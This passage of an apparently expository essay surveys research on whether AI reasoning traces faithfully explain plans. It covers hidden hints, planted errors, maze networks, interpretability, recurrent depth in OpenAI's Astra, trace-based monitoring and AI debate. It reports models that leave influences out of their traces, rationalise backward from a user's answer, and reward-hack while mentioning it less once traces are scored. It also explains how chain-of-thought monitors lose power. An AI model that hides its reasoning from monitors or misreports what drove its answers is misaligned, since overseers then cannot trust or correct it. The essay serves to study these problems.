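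Even by the higher figures, models in many cases omitted something that probably decided their answer. What they omit may also depend on the kind of influence. Young cites a study of logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 mentioned 94.6 per cent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones. A planner with the same pattern would rarely mention good advice it had followed.

Users often see less than the full trace. In a rough keyword count, about 87.5 per cent of the traces mentioned the hint, but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model, the figures were 93 per cent and zero.

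In these experiments, a model can adopt a professor's answer with almost no work and without writing anything down, so the argument that long tasks force models to reason in text gives no reason to expect them to mention the professor. To find out whether models use the reasoning they write, researchers have to change it and see whether the answer changes.

### Errors planted in the trace

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham et al., 2023) added mistakes to models' written reasoning and found that the effect on their answers varied greatly between tasks.

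Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, linked this variation to difficulty. They took questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three written steps, put an error into one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. The model could carry on as if the error weren't there, correct it openly, or follow it to a wrong answer.

Gemma 2, a Google model with 9 billion parameters, followed the error in 3.9 per cent of cases on school mathematics, 22.3 per cent on general knowledge and 40.9 per cent on a set of harder reasoning puzzles. Without interference, it answered 86.5, 74.8 and 57.9 per cent of these questions correctly. The necessity argument predicts a rise like this, although Jia and Mu measured difficulty, not length.

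The type of error could also have caused the rise, because at first only the mathematics questions had altered numbers. Jia and Mu therefore altered numbers in a harder set of arithmetic problems, and Gemma followed the error in 64.5 per cent of cases. Jia and Mu attribute nearly all the variation to difficulty. But when they had earlier planted misleading statements in the same problems, Gemma followed them in less than a quarter of cases. The type of error seems to matter more than their overall analysis suggests.

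Both outcomes are also hard to interpret. Jia and Mu treat a recovery as evidence that the trace did not determine the answer. But a model that writes "wait, the problem says 3, not 7" has used the trace and checked it against the question. A model that follows a planted error on a hard question may have been unable to spot the error. That would show that text in its trace can mislead it, but not that it had needed its own original steps.

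*Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) describes a stricter test, in which a researcher changes one intermediate value and works out what the new answer should be. Suppose a trace for the five-junction map gives the time to D through C as 8 minutes, and the researcher changes it to 11. A planner that relies on its trace should now go through B, which reaches D in 10 minutes. A harmless edit, such as writing "eight" for "8", should not change the route. A planner that passes both parts is responding to the content of the trace and not just to the fact that it was edited.

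A model that passed might still be unable to describe what had influenced it. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) reports an experiment with 45,000 answers from three models, in which researchers inserted hints into the models' reasoning traces. As the title indicates, the hints affected the answers, but the models did not acknowledge this.

### Correct plans after invalid traces

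Ordinary language is ambiguous, so it is often unclear whether a trace written in it is correct. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by using A*, the algorithm from the road map. They trained small networks from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. Each of the 500,000 training examples contained a maze, a record of A*'s search and the resulting path. The record listed the squares that A* added to its open list or finished exploring, with each square's distance from the start and estimated distance to the goal. A program could replay any trace a network produced and reject it at the first impossible operation, such as exploring a wall.

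The researchers then trained other networks on the same mazes and paths, but matched each maze with the search record from a different one. They trained one pair of networks on mazes of narrow corridors and another on mazes with open, cave-like spaces. Finally, they gave all four some reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct paths. The table gives each network's results on its own type of maze.

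| Search records in training | Corridors: correct paths | Of these, with a valid trace | Caves: correct paths | Of these, with a valid trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | 79.9% | 97.7% | 56.2% | 81.1% |
| Swapped | 83.3% | 0% | 89.1% | 0% |
| Matching, then reinforcement learning | 89.6% | 98.2% | 89.1% | 43.4% |
| Swapped, then reinforcement learning | 99.5% | 0% | 98.5% | 0% |

Writing a trace clearly helped, since a network trained on corridor mazes without traces found only 10 per cent of the paths. But the trace didn't have to match the maze. In the caves, reinforcement learning made the network trained on matching traces much better at finding paths, while its traces got worse. Valid traces also became rarer on harder problems. In a separate test with corridor mazes, 87.9 per cent of correct paths had a valid trace when the mazes were as hard as those in training, but only 51.8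 per cent in the hardest group.

However, validity doesn't measure faithfulness, because one impossible operation makes a whole trace invalid even if the network used all the rest, and a valid trace might have had no effect on the path. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) makes the related point that a trace can reflect what a model relied on and still be incorrect. The validity scores may therefore understate how faithful the matching networks were.

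The results from the swapped networks are harder to dismiss, because a search of one maze doesn't contain the reasons for a path through another. These networks must have found their paths in a way nobody could read from the text. They may have done useful computation internally while writing irrelevant operations. If a superhuman planner worked like this, its trace would be useless as an explanation even though the planner needed to write it.

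It is uncertain how far this applies to ordinary language models. The maze networks had about 380 million parameters and had not been trained on human writing, in which the steps of an argument usually bear on its conclusion. Valmeekam and colleagues got largely similar results when they retrained an existing 8-billion-parameter language model on the mazes, but they had again taught the model to write irrelevant traces. The experiments prove that a useful trace can be meaningless, but they do not show that most models' traces are meaningless.

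One of the networks also wrote long traces for easy problems, which could mislead people who take length as a sign of careful thought. The researchers gave it 100 grids where the start and the goal lay in open space, so that A* would need hardly any search. It solved five, and in many of the others it kept writing until it ran out of room.

### Plans inside the network

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) compared the text written by Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, with the model's internal computation. They built a more readable approximation of the network from 30 million "features", many of which respond to something recognisable, such as a particular word or rhyme. They traced how these features influenced one another on a given request, then tested the result by suppressing or boosting features in the original model.

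In one case the model had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". It wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before it wrote the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model phrased the line so that it could end in "habit". They also activated the features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the chosen word 70 per cent of the time.

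This is planning on a very small scale. The model picked a goal and chose words that led to it, but did not write down the goal or the alternatives. A planner could make many short plans like this inside a longer one, and its trace would contain only their results.

The model's explanation of a sum was wrong in a different way. To add 36 and 59, one group of features estimated that the total was near 92, while another computed from the 6 and the 9 that it must end in 5, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools: add the ones, carry the 1 and add the tens. That explanation is unfaithful but harmless, because anyone can use it to check the answer. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating human explanations, and learned to do them through a separate process.

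The model gave that explanation after answering, but a reasoning trace written before the answer can also be misleading. In another test, the model had to find the cosine of 23,423, which it couldn't calculate, and multiply it by 5. The user mentioned having worked out an answer of 4. The model worked backwards from this, dividing 4 by 5, and wrote that the cosine was 0.8. When the researchers changed the user's answer, the model's trace changed to arrive at the new one. On an easier problem involving the square root of 0.64, the model did calculate the root, whatever answer the user suggested.

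The same model can write a faithful trace for one problem and an unfaithful one for the next, and the two may look equally careful. The method Lindsey and colleagues used can expose the difference in particular cases, but it can't establish how common unfaithful traces are. They got satisfying results for only about a quarter of the requests they tried, and they chose their examples from those successes. Even in those examples, the method captured only a small part of the computation.

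### Driving models that reason before they steer

When a planner controls a machine, people can compare its stated reasons with the machine's movements. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) uses driving to test robot-control models that take in camera images, write out reasoning and then output a path. In one scene with a cyclist in the road, a model wrote that it should slow down and then planned to speed up.

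Foutter and colleagues distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. *Mechanistic* faithfulness requires the written reasoning to cause the action. If someone replaced "keep lane" with "turn right" in that reasoning, the car should turn right, whatever the camera image shows. *Behavioural* faithfulness requires only that the scene, the written reasons and the path agree. They show that a mechanistically faithful model would always meet the behavioural standard, but a model could also meet it by choosing a path directly from the image and then writing reasons to match.

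Their formal definition of mechanistic faithfulness is probably too strict, because it allows the image to affect the path only through the text. "Turn right" doesn't specify the curve of the road, so a competent driving model has to use the image too. For an explanation, it would be enough if the text determined the manoeuvre and the image supplied the details.

Mechanistic faithfulness is hard to test during training, so the researchers rewarded behavioural faithfulness. They trained a second model, called Pinocchio, to check whether the scene description, the justification, the chosen manoeuvre and the path were consistent with one another. They then tested the driving models on about 20,000 scenes from Germany. When the models were trained only for accurate paths, all four were consistent in 43.4 per cent of scenes. Adding Pinocchio's reward raised this to 61.4 per cent but made the paths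 slightly less accurate.

Part of that gain may be an artefact, because Google's Gemini both labelled the examples that Pinocchio learned from and judged the final results. The driving model may partly have learned to write what Gemini accepts. In the researchers' check, though, Gemini agreed with most human annotators on 87 to 95 per cent of examples, depending on which link they were judging.

Foutter and colleagues also added hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 scenes, to test whether the models would change both their reasoning and their path. The model trained with Pinocchio responded properly in both respects in only five scenes (7.6 per cent), and the one trained only on paths did so in three (4.5 per cent). These numbers are far too small to show that faithful reasoning makes driving safer.

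A comparison of another driving model before and after reinforcement learning found a result similar to the one from the caves. In a sample of 200 scenes, the training often improved the path even when an annotator judged the reasoning to be the same or worse. Rewarding good outcomes can therefore improve plans without improving the reasons given for them.

### Whether to read traces as reasoning at all

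Subbarao Kambhampati, whose group ran the maze experiments, thinks people should stop reading traces as reasoning. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that traces sound human because models have learned from human text, and that developers usually reward the answer and ignore the trace. When DeepSeek-R1 writes "aha", the only change for its next step is that the text now includes that word, though a reader may imagine a sudden insight. Kambhampati and colleagues accept that a trace may sometimes read as sound reasoning, but think this could be an accident and that users shouldn't rely on it.

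Kambhampati and colleagues also think the mistake does harm. In a study by members of the group, people who couldn't check an answer were more likely to accept it, even if it was wrong, when they saw a trace or a summary of one. The group also writes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't show users the text their models produce before answering. If so, Corrêa and colleagues may have read summaries of Gemini's reasoning. Kambhampati's group recommends having a person or a separate program verify the solution itself.

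The best answer to this view is to accept the maze results and examine what a given model's traces do. On hard questions, changing one step often changed Gemma's answer, and Jia and Mu found that its continuation then tended to repeat words from the planted error. Lanham and colleagues found that the benefit of a trace did not seem to come from its exact wording, or solely from the extra computation that writing it allows. If the words in traces did not carry their ordinary meaning, paraphrasing them should have removed much of the benefit. But that evidence is from 2023, before developers made heavy use of reinforcement learning on final answers.

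*State over Tokens* (2025) argues that the words of a trace help produce the answer and can sometimes be read as logical steps, but don't faithfully explain the computation behind them. They are more like stored results. For example, the entry "D 11" on A*'s open list shows that the planner has found a way to D and how promising that route looks, but not how the planner got the number.

Young credits Baker and colleagues with the argument that traces may remain highly informative for monitoring even when they are unfaithful. Suppose a planner favours routes past a certain petrol station, and this preference appears in 70 per cent of its traces, about the average rate in Young's experiment. If the omissions are independent, an investigator who reads three traces has a 97 per cent chance (1 − 0.3³) of seeing it at least once. At 13.9 per cent, the rate for one of Young's models when told it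 had given the answer before, the chance would be 36 per cent.

A driver asking about today's route can rely on the trace less than the investigator can. Even at the higher rate, there is a 30 per cent chance that the trace leaves out the petrol station, and the driver couldn't tell from the text. Traces are therefore better evidence about a planner's habits than about its reasons for a particular plan. For a particular plan, Kambhampati's advice to verify the plan itself is sounder, provided someone is able to do so.

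## Whether rising ability makes reasoning less readable

People who rely on a planner's reasoning trace need the next version's trace to be worth reading too. Korbak and colleagues warned in 2025 that traces might not stay readable, and by September 2026 OpenAI had reported that its newest model's reasoning was harder to follow than the previous model's. Language models may lose readable reasoning as they become more capable.

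Most of the evidence concerns *monitorability*, meaning how well a reader of a trace can tell what the model is doing or about to do. This is a lower standard than explanation, so a fall in monitorability suggests that traces also explain less, but a high score doesn't show that a trace contains the reasons for a plan.

### Doing more without writing

A model's *no-trace capability* is what it can do without writing any reasoning before it answers. Researchers often express it as a time horizon. A model with a no-trace horizon of ten minutes can solve about half of the problems that take a person ten minutes.

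This capability seems to grow as the underlying network gets better at predicting text. The usual measure of prediction is *perplexity*. For a text of N words,

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log p(word | the words before it) ),

where p is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. Suppose the model gave three successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their geometric mean is 1/4, so the perplexity is 4, and the model was on average as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words. Lower is better. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues for using this number to compare developers' progress: Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, describes other training methods as mostly harnessing an intelligence that comes from learning to predict.

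Better prediction plausibly reduces a model's need to write out its reasoning. People often state a result without showing how they got it. To predict the "12" in "the fastest route from A to E takes 12 minutes", a network has to find the route internally, before it produces the next word. Training that lowers perplexity rewards the network for doing this, and it can use the same skill later when a user asks for a plan.

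The most direct evidence is OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (10 November 2026). The researchers examined pretraining (the first and longest stage of training, on a large body of text), architecture, reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models. As stand-ins for monitorability, they tracked no-trace capability and *controllability*, which is how well a model can follow instructions about what its trace should look like.

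Models with lower perplexity after pretraining tended to reason better without writing out a trace, as did models with certain architectural changes. Reinforcement learning and model-written text could increase controllability. OpenAI concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their traces as developers scale them up.

The researchers call both of their proxy measures imperfect. Both measure what a model could do, but a driver reading a trace depends on what the model usually does, and it may tend to write more than it needs to or leave out something important.

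In the December post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) also gathers evidence that the perplexity of a base model, meaning the network after pretraining, correlates strongly with the no-trace capability of the finished models built from it. draganover asks every leading developer to publish the relationship between its models' perplexity and their no-trace time horizons, as OpenAI has done. Models with lower perplexity also tend to be newer and larger, with different training data, so the correlation can't show how much of the effect comes from better prediction. This matters little for a forecast, since developers are likely to keep changing all of these together.

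### Running the same layers again

Korbak and colleagues' argument from necessity relies on a Transformer having a fixed number of layers, a limit that *recurrent depth* weakens. A looped Transformer runs the output of a block of layers back through the same block before writing its next word. The 100-layer network in the earlier example had to write at least nine times during a 1,000-step task. If all its layers ran four times, it could do 400 steps between words and would need to write only twice.

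Looping is a milder change than some forms of latent reasoning. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* explains that a looped network carries nothing extra from one word to the next, so its unwritten computation can't accumulate over a whole answer. A network of 32 layers that runs twice is no deeper than one of 64 layers that runs once. The worry is that the number of loops may be easy to increase. Adding layers makes training slower and more expensive, whereas developers might train a looped network with few loops and run it with many.

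Nobody outside the leading companies knows whether that would work at their scale. According to the essay's summary of published research, which a Claude model wrote for the essay's author, one network with 3.5 billion parameters was trained with an average of 32 loops and could use 64 afterwards, but the largest published looped network, with 20 billion parameters, uses two loops. In some experiments, performance became unpredictable when networks ran more loops than they had in training.

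Researchers also disagree about how much hidden depth is too much. The safety researcher Fabien Roger once proposed a limit of 100,000 operations in sequence between readable words. GPT-3 does about 400, so it could loop 250 times between words and stay within that limit. Geoffrey Irving, another safety researcher, called a limit in the hundreds "a fake bound". He had asked experts on circuit complexity, who told him that limiting a computation's depth achieves little unless the limit is very low.

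Measurements of no-trace capability give Irving some support. A study that the essay's author worked on estimated that a network needs only 1.3 times as many layers to double its no-trace time horizon. If that ratio held throughout, doubling the layers would multiply the horizon by about six. The author has limited confidence in the figure, and expects an extra loop through existing layers to extend the horizon less than adding the same number of new layers would.

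Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has proposed that developers track the longest computation a network can do without passing through natural language. Developers could calculate this length from the network's design before training it. Redwood deliberately left out some later training choices that can make reasoning traces much more or less readable.

### Rewards for answers

Reinforcement learning on final results adds a different kind of pressure, because it does not reward written steps that only a reader needs. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe two tasks for a reasoning trace. The trace develops because it helps produce outputs that score well, but a monitor then uses it to predict what the model will do, and whether it serves that second task is partly luck.

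Every written word takes computing time, so developers may reward brevity, which adds to the pressure against readable reasoning. Anwar and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B to answer science questions correctly with shorter reasoning traces. Another language model rated the traces from 0 to 4 for completeness and clarity. The average score fell from 3.79 to 3.62 after 100 training steps and to 3.48 after 200, a modest loss that left the traces mostly readable.

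Reinforcement learning doesn't always make traces worse. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) examined reports that monitorability improves early in such training, and found that it sometimes does, but that the improvement depends strongly on the training data, particularly on how varied they are. The evidence on controllability has also shifted. In March 2026 OpenAI found that its models were poor at controlling their traces and got worse with more training after pretraining, but the November study found that reinforcement learning can make them better at it.

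Directly rewarding good-looking traces, an obvious remedy, can lead a model to leave more out of them. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes an analysis from Google's safety report on its Gemini 4 Argon model. In a small training run where the scoring depended partly on the trace, signs of *reward hacking* (getting a high score without doing the task as intended) rose by 26 per cent, while words associated with it became 61 per cent less common. The share of hacks that went unmentioned in the trace rose from 11.2 per cent at the start to 36.4 per cent by the end. In a comparable run where the scoring did not depend on the trace, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before.

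OpenAI tries to avoid the problem by not scoring traces. This removes a direct incentive to leave things out, but it also means nothing in training rewards a clear trace.

### GPT-6 Astra

These questions became a public dispute in September 2026, around the release of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The news site The Information reported that Astra used recurrent depth and that OpenAI was limiting the technique to keep the model's reasoning readable. In *Red Alert*, Marcus (2026) responded that OpenAI was about to cross a safety "redline" by making its models harder to monitor.

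Pachocki replied publicly that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". He said the depth of computation in OpenAI's current models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of that in GPT-4, from 2023. On that account, Astra still has to write things down to do long tasks. But if 1.3 times as many layers can double a no-trace horizon, a factor of two in depth isn't negligible.

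Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, welcomed the figure but noted that it was consistent with a "dial" that OpenAI had set low and could easily turn up. He asked whether the company could run Astra at much greater depth with little extra training, and whether the design made it natural to add depth in later models. *What is neuralese?*, an essay critical of OpenAI's assurances, adds that outsiders have no direct evidence for the company's claims about Astra's depth or its effect on monitorability. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) points out that Pachocki was in an awkward position, because he had co-written the 2025 warning, which asked developers to measure and report this kind of information. A European code of practice now calls for it to be filed with the EU's AI Office.

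OpenAI's own tests confirmed part of the criticism. According to the system card, the safety report OpenAI published with the model, Astra's traces contain less evidence of misbehaviour than those of earlier models. Astra also writes shorter traces than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens (words or word fragments), Astra followed instructions about the form of its reasoning 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 16.1 per cent for Sol.

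The UK's AI Security Institute estimated Astra's no-trace horizon on mathematics at about 30 minutes, far above the trend for earlier GPT models. The institute warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate the estimate. Other researchers can't easily check the estimate, because OpenAI doesn't offer the public a version of Astra with its written reasoning turned off.

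The results were better for tasks that Astra couldn't do without writing, where OpenAI found no sign that the model could keep the necessary reasoning out of its trace. This is what the argument from necessity predicts, and it is the best evidence so far that the argument holds for a leading model. But the argument covers fewer tasks as the no-trace horizon grows, because a model can then give routes it once had to work out in writing without showing any reasoning.

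OpenAI researchers attributed the decline to a jump in intelligence, and denied that changes in architecture or direct pressure on the trace had caused it. That would be worse for readable planning than the explanation critics feared, because a company can stop looping its networks but can't easily give up the ability its customers pay for.

Pachocki (2026) set out OpenAI's view in *An Alien Mind* on 6 September. He called reading traces the company's "primary bet" for checking how its models behave in new situations, but wrote that its ability to rely on them was "progressively diminishing" for three reasons. First, models now mix their reasoning with tool use and messages to people and other AI systems. Developers have to supervise much of this other activity, which makes it harder to keep the reasoning itself free of supervision. Second, models are getting better at reasoning about their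 own reasoning and manipulating it. Third, better pretraining has made them much more capable without written reasoning.

The first of these causes concerns how people use the models, so ability can't be the only factor. Cheng reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which solved more planning problems than any other model in Corrêa and colleagues' test, still had more control over its traces in October 2026 than any current model, including newer and stronger ones. Controllability evidently depends on how a developer trains a model as well as on the model's ability.

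Pachocki thinks the difficulties can perhaps be overcome. He hopes to improve traces by better understanding how different training objectives interact, and to combine reading the traces with monitors that have direct access to the network's internal numbers.

### Training for informative traces

Anwar and colleagues tested whether developers can deliberately restore readability. Their method rewards a trace for being informative about the output that follows it. It had to avoid rewarding traces for passing a particular monitor's checks, since a model can learn to pass them and change nothing else. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) had introduced this measure of informativeness as an addition to ordinary reinforcement learning, and the new work makes it a separate stage of training.

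For each request x, the model writes n traces, z₁ to zₙ, each followed by an output. The reward for a trace z and its output o is

r = (1/|o|) × [ log p(o | x, z) − log( average of p(o | x, zₖ) over all n traces ) ],

where |o| is the length of the output. The reward is high when the output is much more likely after its own trace than after the others. Suppose a route planner writes four traces. After one that mentions the closed bridge, it gives A–C–D–E a probability of 0.9, and after each of the other three a probability of 0.3. The average is 0.45, so the trace has doubled the probability of its output, and the bracket comes to log 2, or about 0.69. If the planner gave A–C–D–E the same probability whatever it had written, the bracket would be zero.

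Averaged over many samples, this reward estimates the *conditional mutual information* between trace and output, which is how much the trace reduces uncertainty about the output for a reader who already knows the request. Anwar and colleagues added a cap on the reward for the most informative quarter of the traces, so that training would concentrate on improving the rest. They also added a penalty for changing which outputs follow a given trace, which discourages the model from inventing a private code.

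They tried the method on three models whose traces other kinds of training had made less informative.

| Model before the new training | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to write short traces | Readability on science questions (0 to 4) | 3.48 | about 3.66 |
| Trained to write code under pressure from a monitor | Cheating programs that a monitor caught from the trace | 1.4% | 37.4% |
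| Trained on invented documents about hiding product defects | Deceptive answers that a monitor caught from the trace | 39.5% | 93.1% |

False alarms in the coding test rose only slightly, from 2.9 to 3.9 per cent. Rewarding the same model for longer traces raised the share of cheating that the monitor caught to only 3.9 per cent, so length explains little of the gain in detection. The method also helped a model that had not been deliberately made less readable. On three sets of harmful requests, monitors got better at predicting from part of a trace whether the answer would be safe, even though the traces had become shorter.

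Some of the improvement came from changes in what the models did. After the training, the coding model cheated in 26.6 per cent of its answers, down from 86.3 per cent, and wrote correct programs 48.6 per cent of the time, up from 11.2 per cent. It had mostly switched from writing traces that led to cheating to writing traces that led to programs that did not cheat. This change was welcome, but a planner might similarly shift towards plans that are easier to put into words, whether or not they are better.

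The evidence that written reasoning came to affect the answer more is weaker. In the model with shortened traces, the share of traces with at least one passage that clearly affected the answer rose from 37.4 to 41.9 per cent, but the margins of error overlap widely.

Another limitation is that the method rewards a trace for indicating which of several possible outputs the planner will give, which is different from explaining the choice. If a planner is certain to recommend A–C–D–E whatever it writes, no trace is rewarded, even one that correctly says the bridge is closed. When the route is uncertain, a trace that announced it without giving a reason would do well. Anwar and colleagues checked for this by deleting copied answers from the traces. The gains hardly changed, so their models had learned to do more than copy answers. But a trace that lets a monitor predict a plan may still not explain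 why the plan is good.

The models in these experiments were also much weaker than Astra. Anwar and colleagues say further work must establish whether the gains survive continued training, particularly as models get better at working without a trace. Still, the results show that a loss of readability can be partly reversed, and that developers can do more than leave the trace alone or score it for looking good.

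### What readable reasoning costs

Longer traces are usually easier to monitor, according to *Monitoring Monitorability*, a study by OpenAI researchers. A developer can therefore often get a more informative trace, with similar ability, by running a smaller model that thinks at length instead of a large one that thinks briefly, though each answer takes more computing time.

Anwar and colleagues measured a similar trade-off. On the science questions, their method recovered 56 per cent of the readability that the model had lost when it learned to write short traces, but gave up about a fifth of the reduction in length. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 24 per cent and gave up more than a quarter of the reduction. Accuracy on the mathematics and on a broad test of knowledge stayed the same or improved. The drawback in these tests was mainly longer traces, and it was worst on the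 mathematics problems, which most resemble long plans.

Giving up recurrent depth would have a different drawback, since a network might need more parameters to perform as well. One commentator on Astra cites a finding that running a block of layers twice makes a network perform as if it had about 1.38 times as many parameters. If that held for the largest models, a network without looping would need 10 trillion parameters to match a looped one with about 7.25 trillion.

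Limiting pretraining itself would have the greatest drawbacks. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated that, among open-weight models, ability at a fixed perplexity rises about 52 per cent as fast as it does at the frontier, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 per cent. A cap on perplexity might therefore roughly halve the speed of progress, though Ivanov is unsure whether the estimate applies to the leading companies' models. Developers would also put more effort into reinforcement learning under a cap, and OpenAI found in November that reinforcement learning can give models more control over what they write.

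## Whether people can check a plan they could not have made

If planners' reasoning becomes harder to read, people may have to check plans without understanding them. Fok and Weld argued that someone who can verify an answer doesn't need to know how a machine reached it, and Kambhampati's group gives similar advice about language models. Christiano has described the choice people face when they can neither verify the answer nor follow the reasoning. Suppose an AI system recommends a design for a particle accelerator and justifies it with a physics argument nobody can follow. People can build the accelerator and see whether it works, or they can refuse and give up every good design they don't understand. They could avoid this choice if they were able to check plans they could not have made.

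### Finding a plan and checking one

A computer can confirm in a split second that two 1,000-digit primes multiply to a given number, but recovering the primes from that number is practically impossible. Cook (2024) uses this example in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* to argue that an unreliable AI can still be useful when its answers are easy to check.

Christiano thinks checking is much easier than inventing in almost every field of research. A mediocre computer scientist can recognise an important new idea, and physicists can confirm that quantum mechanics explains their measurements far more easily than they could have come up with the theory. Anyone who can run tests on a computer chip can find out whether it is good. But to judge software, he would want to use it, read clear explanations of how it works and see good tests.

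*Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* argues that the intuition that checking a solution is easier than finding one comes from thinking about problems in NP. Solutions to those problems are easy to check by definition, so they can't show that solutions to other problems are easy to check. A customer who hires a programmer, for example, may find it as hard to state exactly what the program should do as to write it. Experts can also miss subtle flaws. Mathematicians accepted Alfred Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem for 11 years before one of them found the mistake.

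Plans are also hard to check because many of their effects appear only after people carry them out. An engineer can test a chip before anyone buys it, but a city that reorganises its hospitals may wait years to see what happens to patients. Judging the plan by early results could make matters worse. Christiano has compared this to a company that bases every decision on quick experiments with easily measured numbers. The numbers would improve while the company used up what it didn't measure, such as its customers' goodwill and the quality of its code.

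Flaws may also be harder to find when a system has learned to produce plans that merely look good. Christiano accepts that someone could design a chip that looks useful but isn't, but thinks this would be much harder than designing a useful one. Recognising a sound argument that the chip is useless should be easier than designing either chip. This suggests using a second AI system to look for such arguments.

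### Debate before a limited judge

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) developed this idea in *AI safety via debate*. Two systems state their answers to a question, then take turns making short statements. A person decides which system gave the most true and useful information, and training rewards the winner and penalizes the loser. The method works only if it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

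Suppose a wholesaler has one van and 60 pharmacies and hospitals to supply. A planner produces a schedule with hundreds of steps and states that everything will arrive by 5 p.m. A critic, another copy of the same system, objects that one hospital's loading bay closes at noon and the van gets there at 12:20. The planner answers that the front desk takes parcels all afternoon. The critic replies that the desk accepts nothing over 10 kilograms, and this parcel weighs 14. The planner has no answer, so the manager checks the weight on the parcel's label and rejects the plan without reading the schedule.

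If the plan is sound, the planner can answer any objection the critic chooses. So if a manager trusts the critic to pick its best objection and that objection fails, the manager can treat this as evidence for the whole plan. The manager still won't know what makes the plan good. Irving and colleagues compare this to Go, where a novice can't judge a single move by AlphaZero but can watch two copies of it finish the game and count the score.

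They also proved how much a limited judge could settle this way if both systems argued perfectly. Write *q* for the question, x₁, x₃ and so on for the planner's statements, and x₂, x₄ and so on for the critic's. The judge *H* is any procedure whose running time grows as a polynomial in the size of the question. The planner can win if

there is an x₁ such that, for every x₂, there is an x₃ … such that H(q, x₁, x₂, x₃, …) = true.

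A judge who hears no statements can settle only the problems it could solve alone. If the planner makes one statement, the judge can settle any problem in NP, because the statement can be a proof. If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the size of the question, debate can settle every problem in PSPACE, including planning problems that may have no short proof.

A short debate can settle a dispute about a long plan by repeatedly halving the disputed part. Say the schedule has 1,024 steps and the two systems disagree about where the van will end up. The planner states where the van will be after step 512. If the critic accepts this, the disagreement is in the second half, and otherwise it is in the first. The planner then states the van's position in the middle of the disputed half, and so on. After ten rounds they disagree about a single step, which the manager can check. A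 plan with a million steps would need only 20 rounds. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves more generally that, for any problem debate can decide, the number of times a judge needs to consult the transcript grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size.

The judge may not know the concepts involved. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute about a proof thousands of pages long, in a branch of mathematics the judge has never studied. The critic has to name the first mistake, and the two systems narrow the dispute to one inference. The judge might then be able to confirm that its conclusion follows from its premises without knowing what many of the terms mean. Irving and colleagues expected readers to be uneasy about this, and thought only experiments could show whether people judge such steps reliably.

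Halving also fails when chance affects the plan. A dishonest planner could describe a trip on which the van meets 30 green lights in a row. If each light has an even chance of being green, this would happen about once in a billion trips, but each green light is plausible, so checking a single step would not reveal the problem. Irving and colleagues left open how to debate such forecasts, which is a serious gap for planning because most real plans depend on chance.

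### Flaws that neither side can find

The theorem also assumes systems with unlimited computing power, which no real planner has. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that when people debated physics questions under similar rules, a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a mistake that neither side could find.

Their example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two primes nobody has found. An honest debater can show with a quick test that the number isn't prime. A dishonest one says that it is prime because it has no factor below some number X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these two claims is false, but anyone who could always tell which one could find the factors.

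Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this argument to fool a judge, because it looks so different from the honest one. The physics arguments were harder to tell apart because the honest ones were also long and fragile. In one honest argument, less than half of which was written out, the largest disagreement about any single step was between near certainty and 96 per cent confidence. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99 per cent confident about a step. Checking steps at random helps little in such cases. If one step in 1,000 is wrong, a judge who checks ten of them has a 1 per cent chance of finding it.

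The gap between experts and laypeople makes plans harder to check. Barnes and Christiano point out that experts can often be justifiably 90 per cent confident of something without being able to write down, in a reasonable time, an argument that a layperson could check at every step. Experts have concepts that make their reasoning compact, and they may trust those concepts because of long experience. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* similarly notes that a computation can be short in a form that an AI system can judge but impossibly long in a form that people can judge.

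Barnes and Christiano concluded that when debaters have limited computing power, people can trust only what those debaters can verify. In complexity theory terms, this narrows the problems debate can settle from PSPACE to roughly those with short proofs that a program can check using some random tests. They thought many important decisions would have no such proof.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) responded in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* with new rules that no longer require the critic to find the mistake. A prover breaks its claim into smaller ones, and an estimator gives each a probability of being true. The prover then chooses a claim whose probability it says is too high or too low, and breaks that one down in turn. At the end, a person judges a claim small enough to check. The prover gains only if it was right about the direction of the estimator's error,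 and it gains more when the error is larger.

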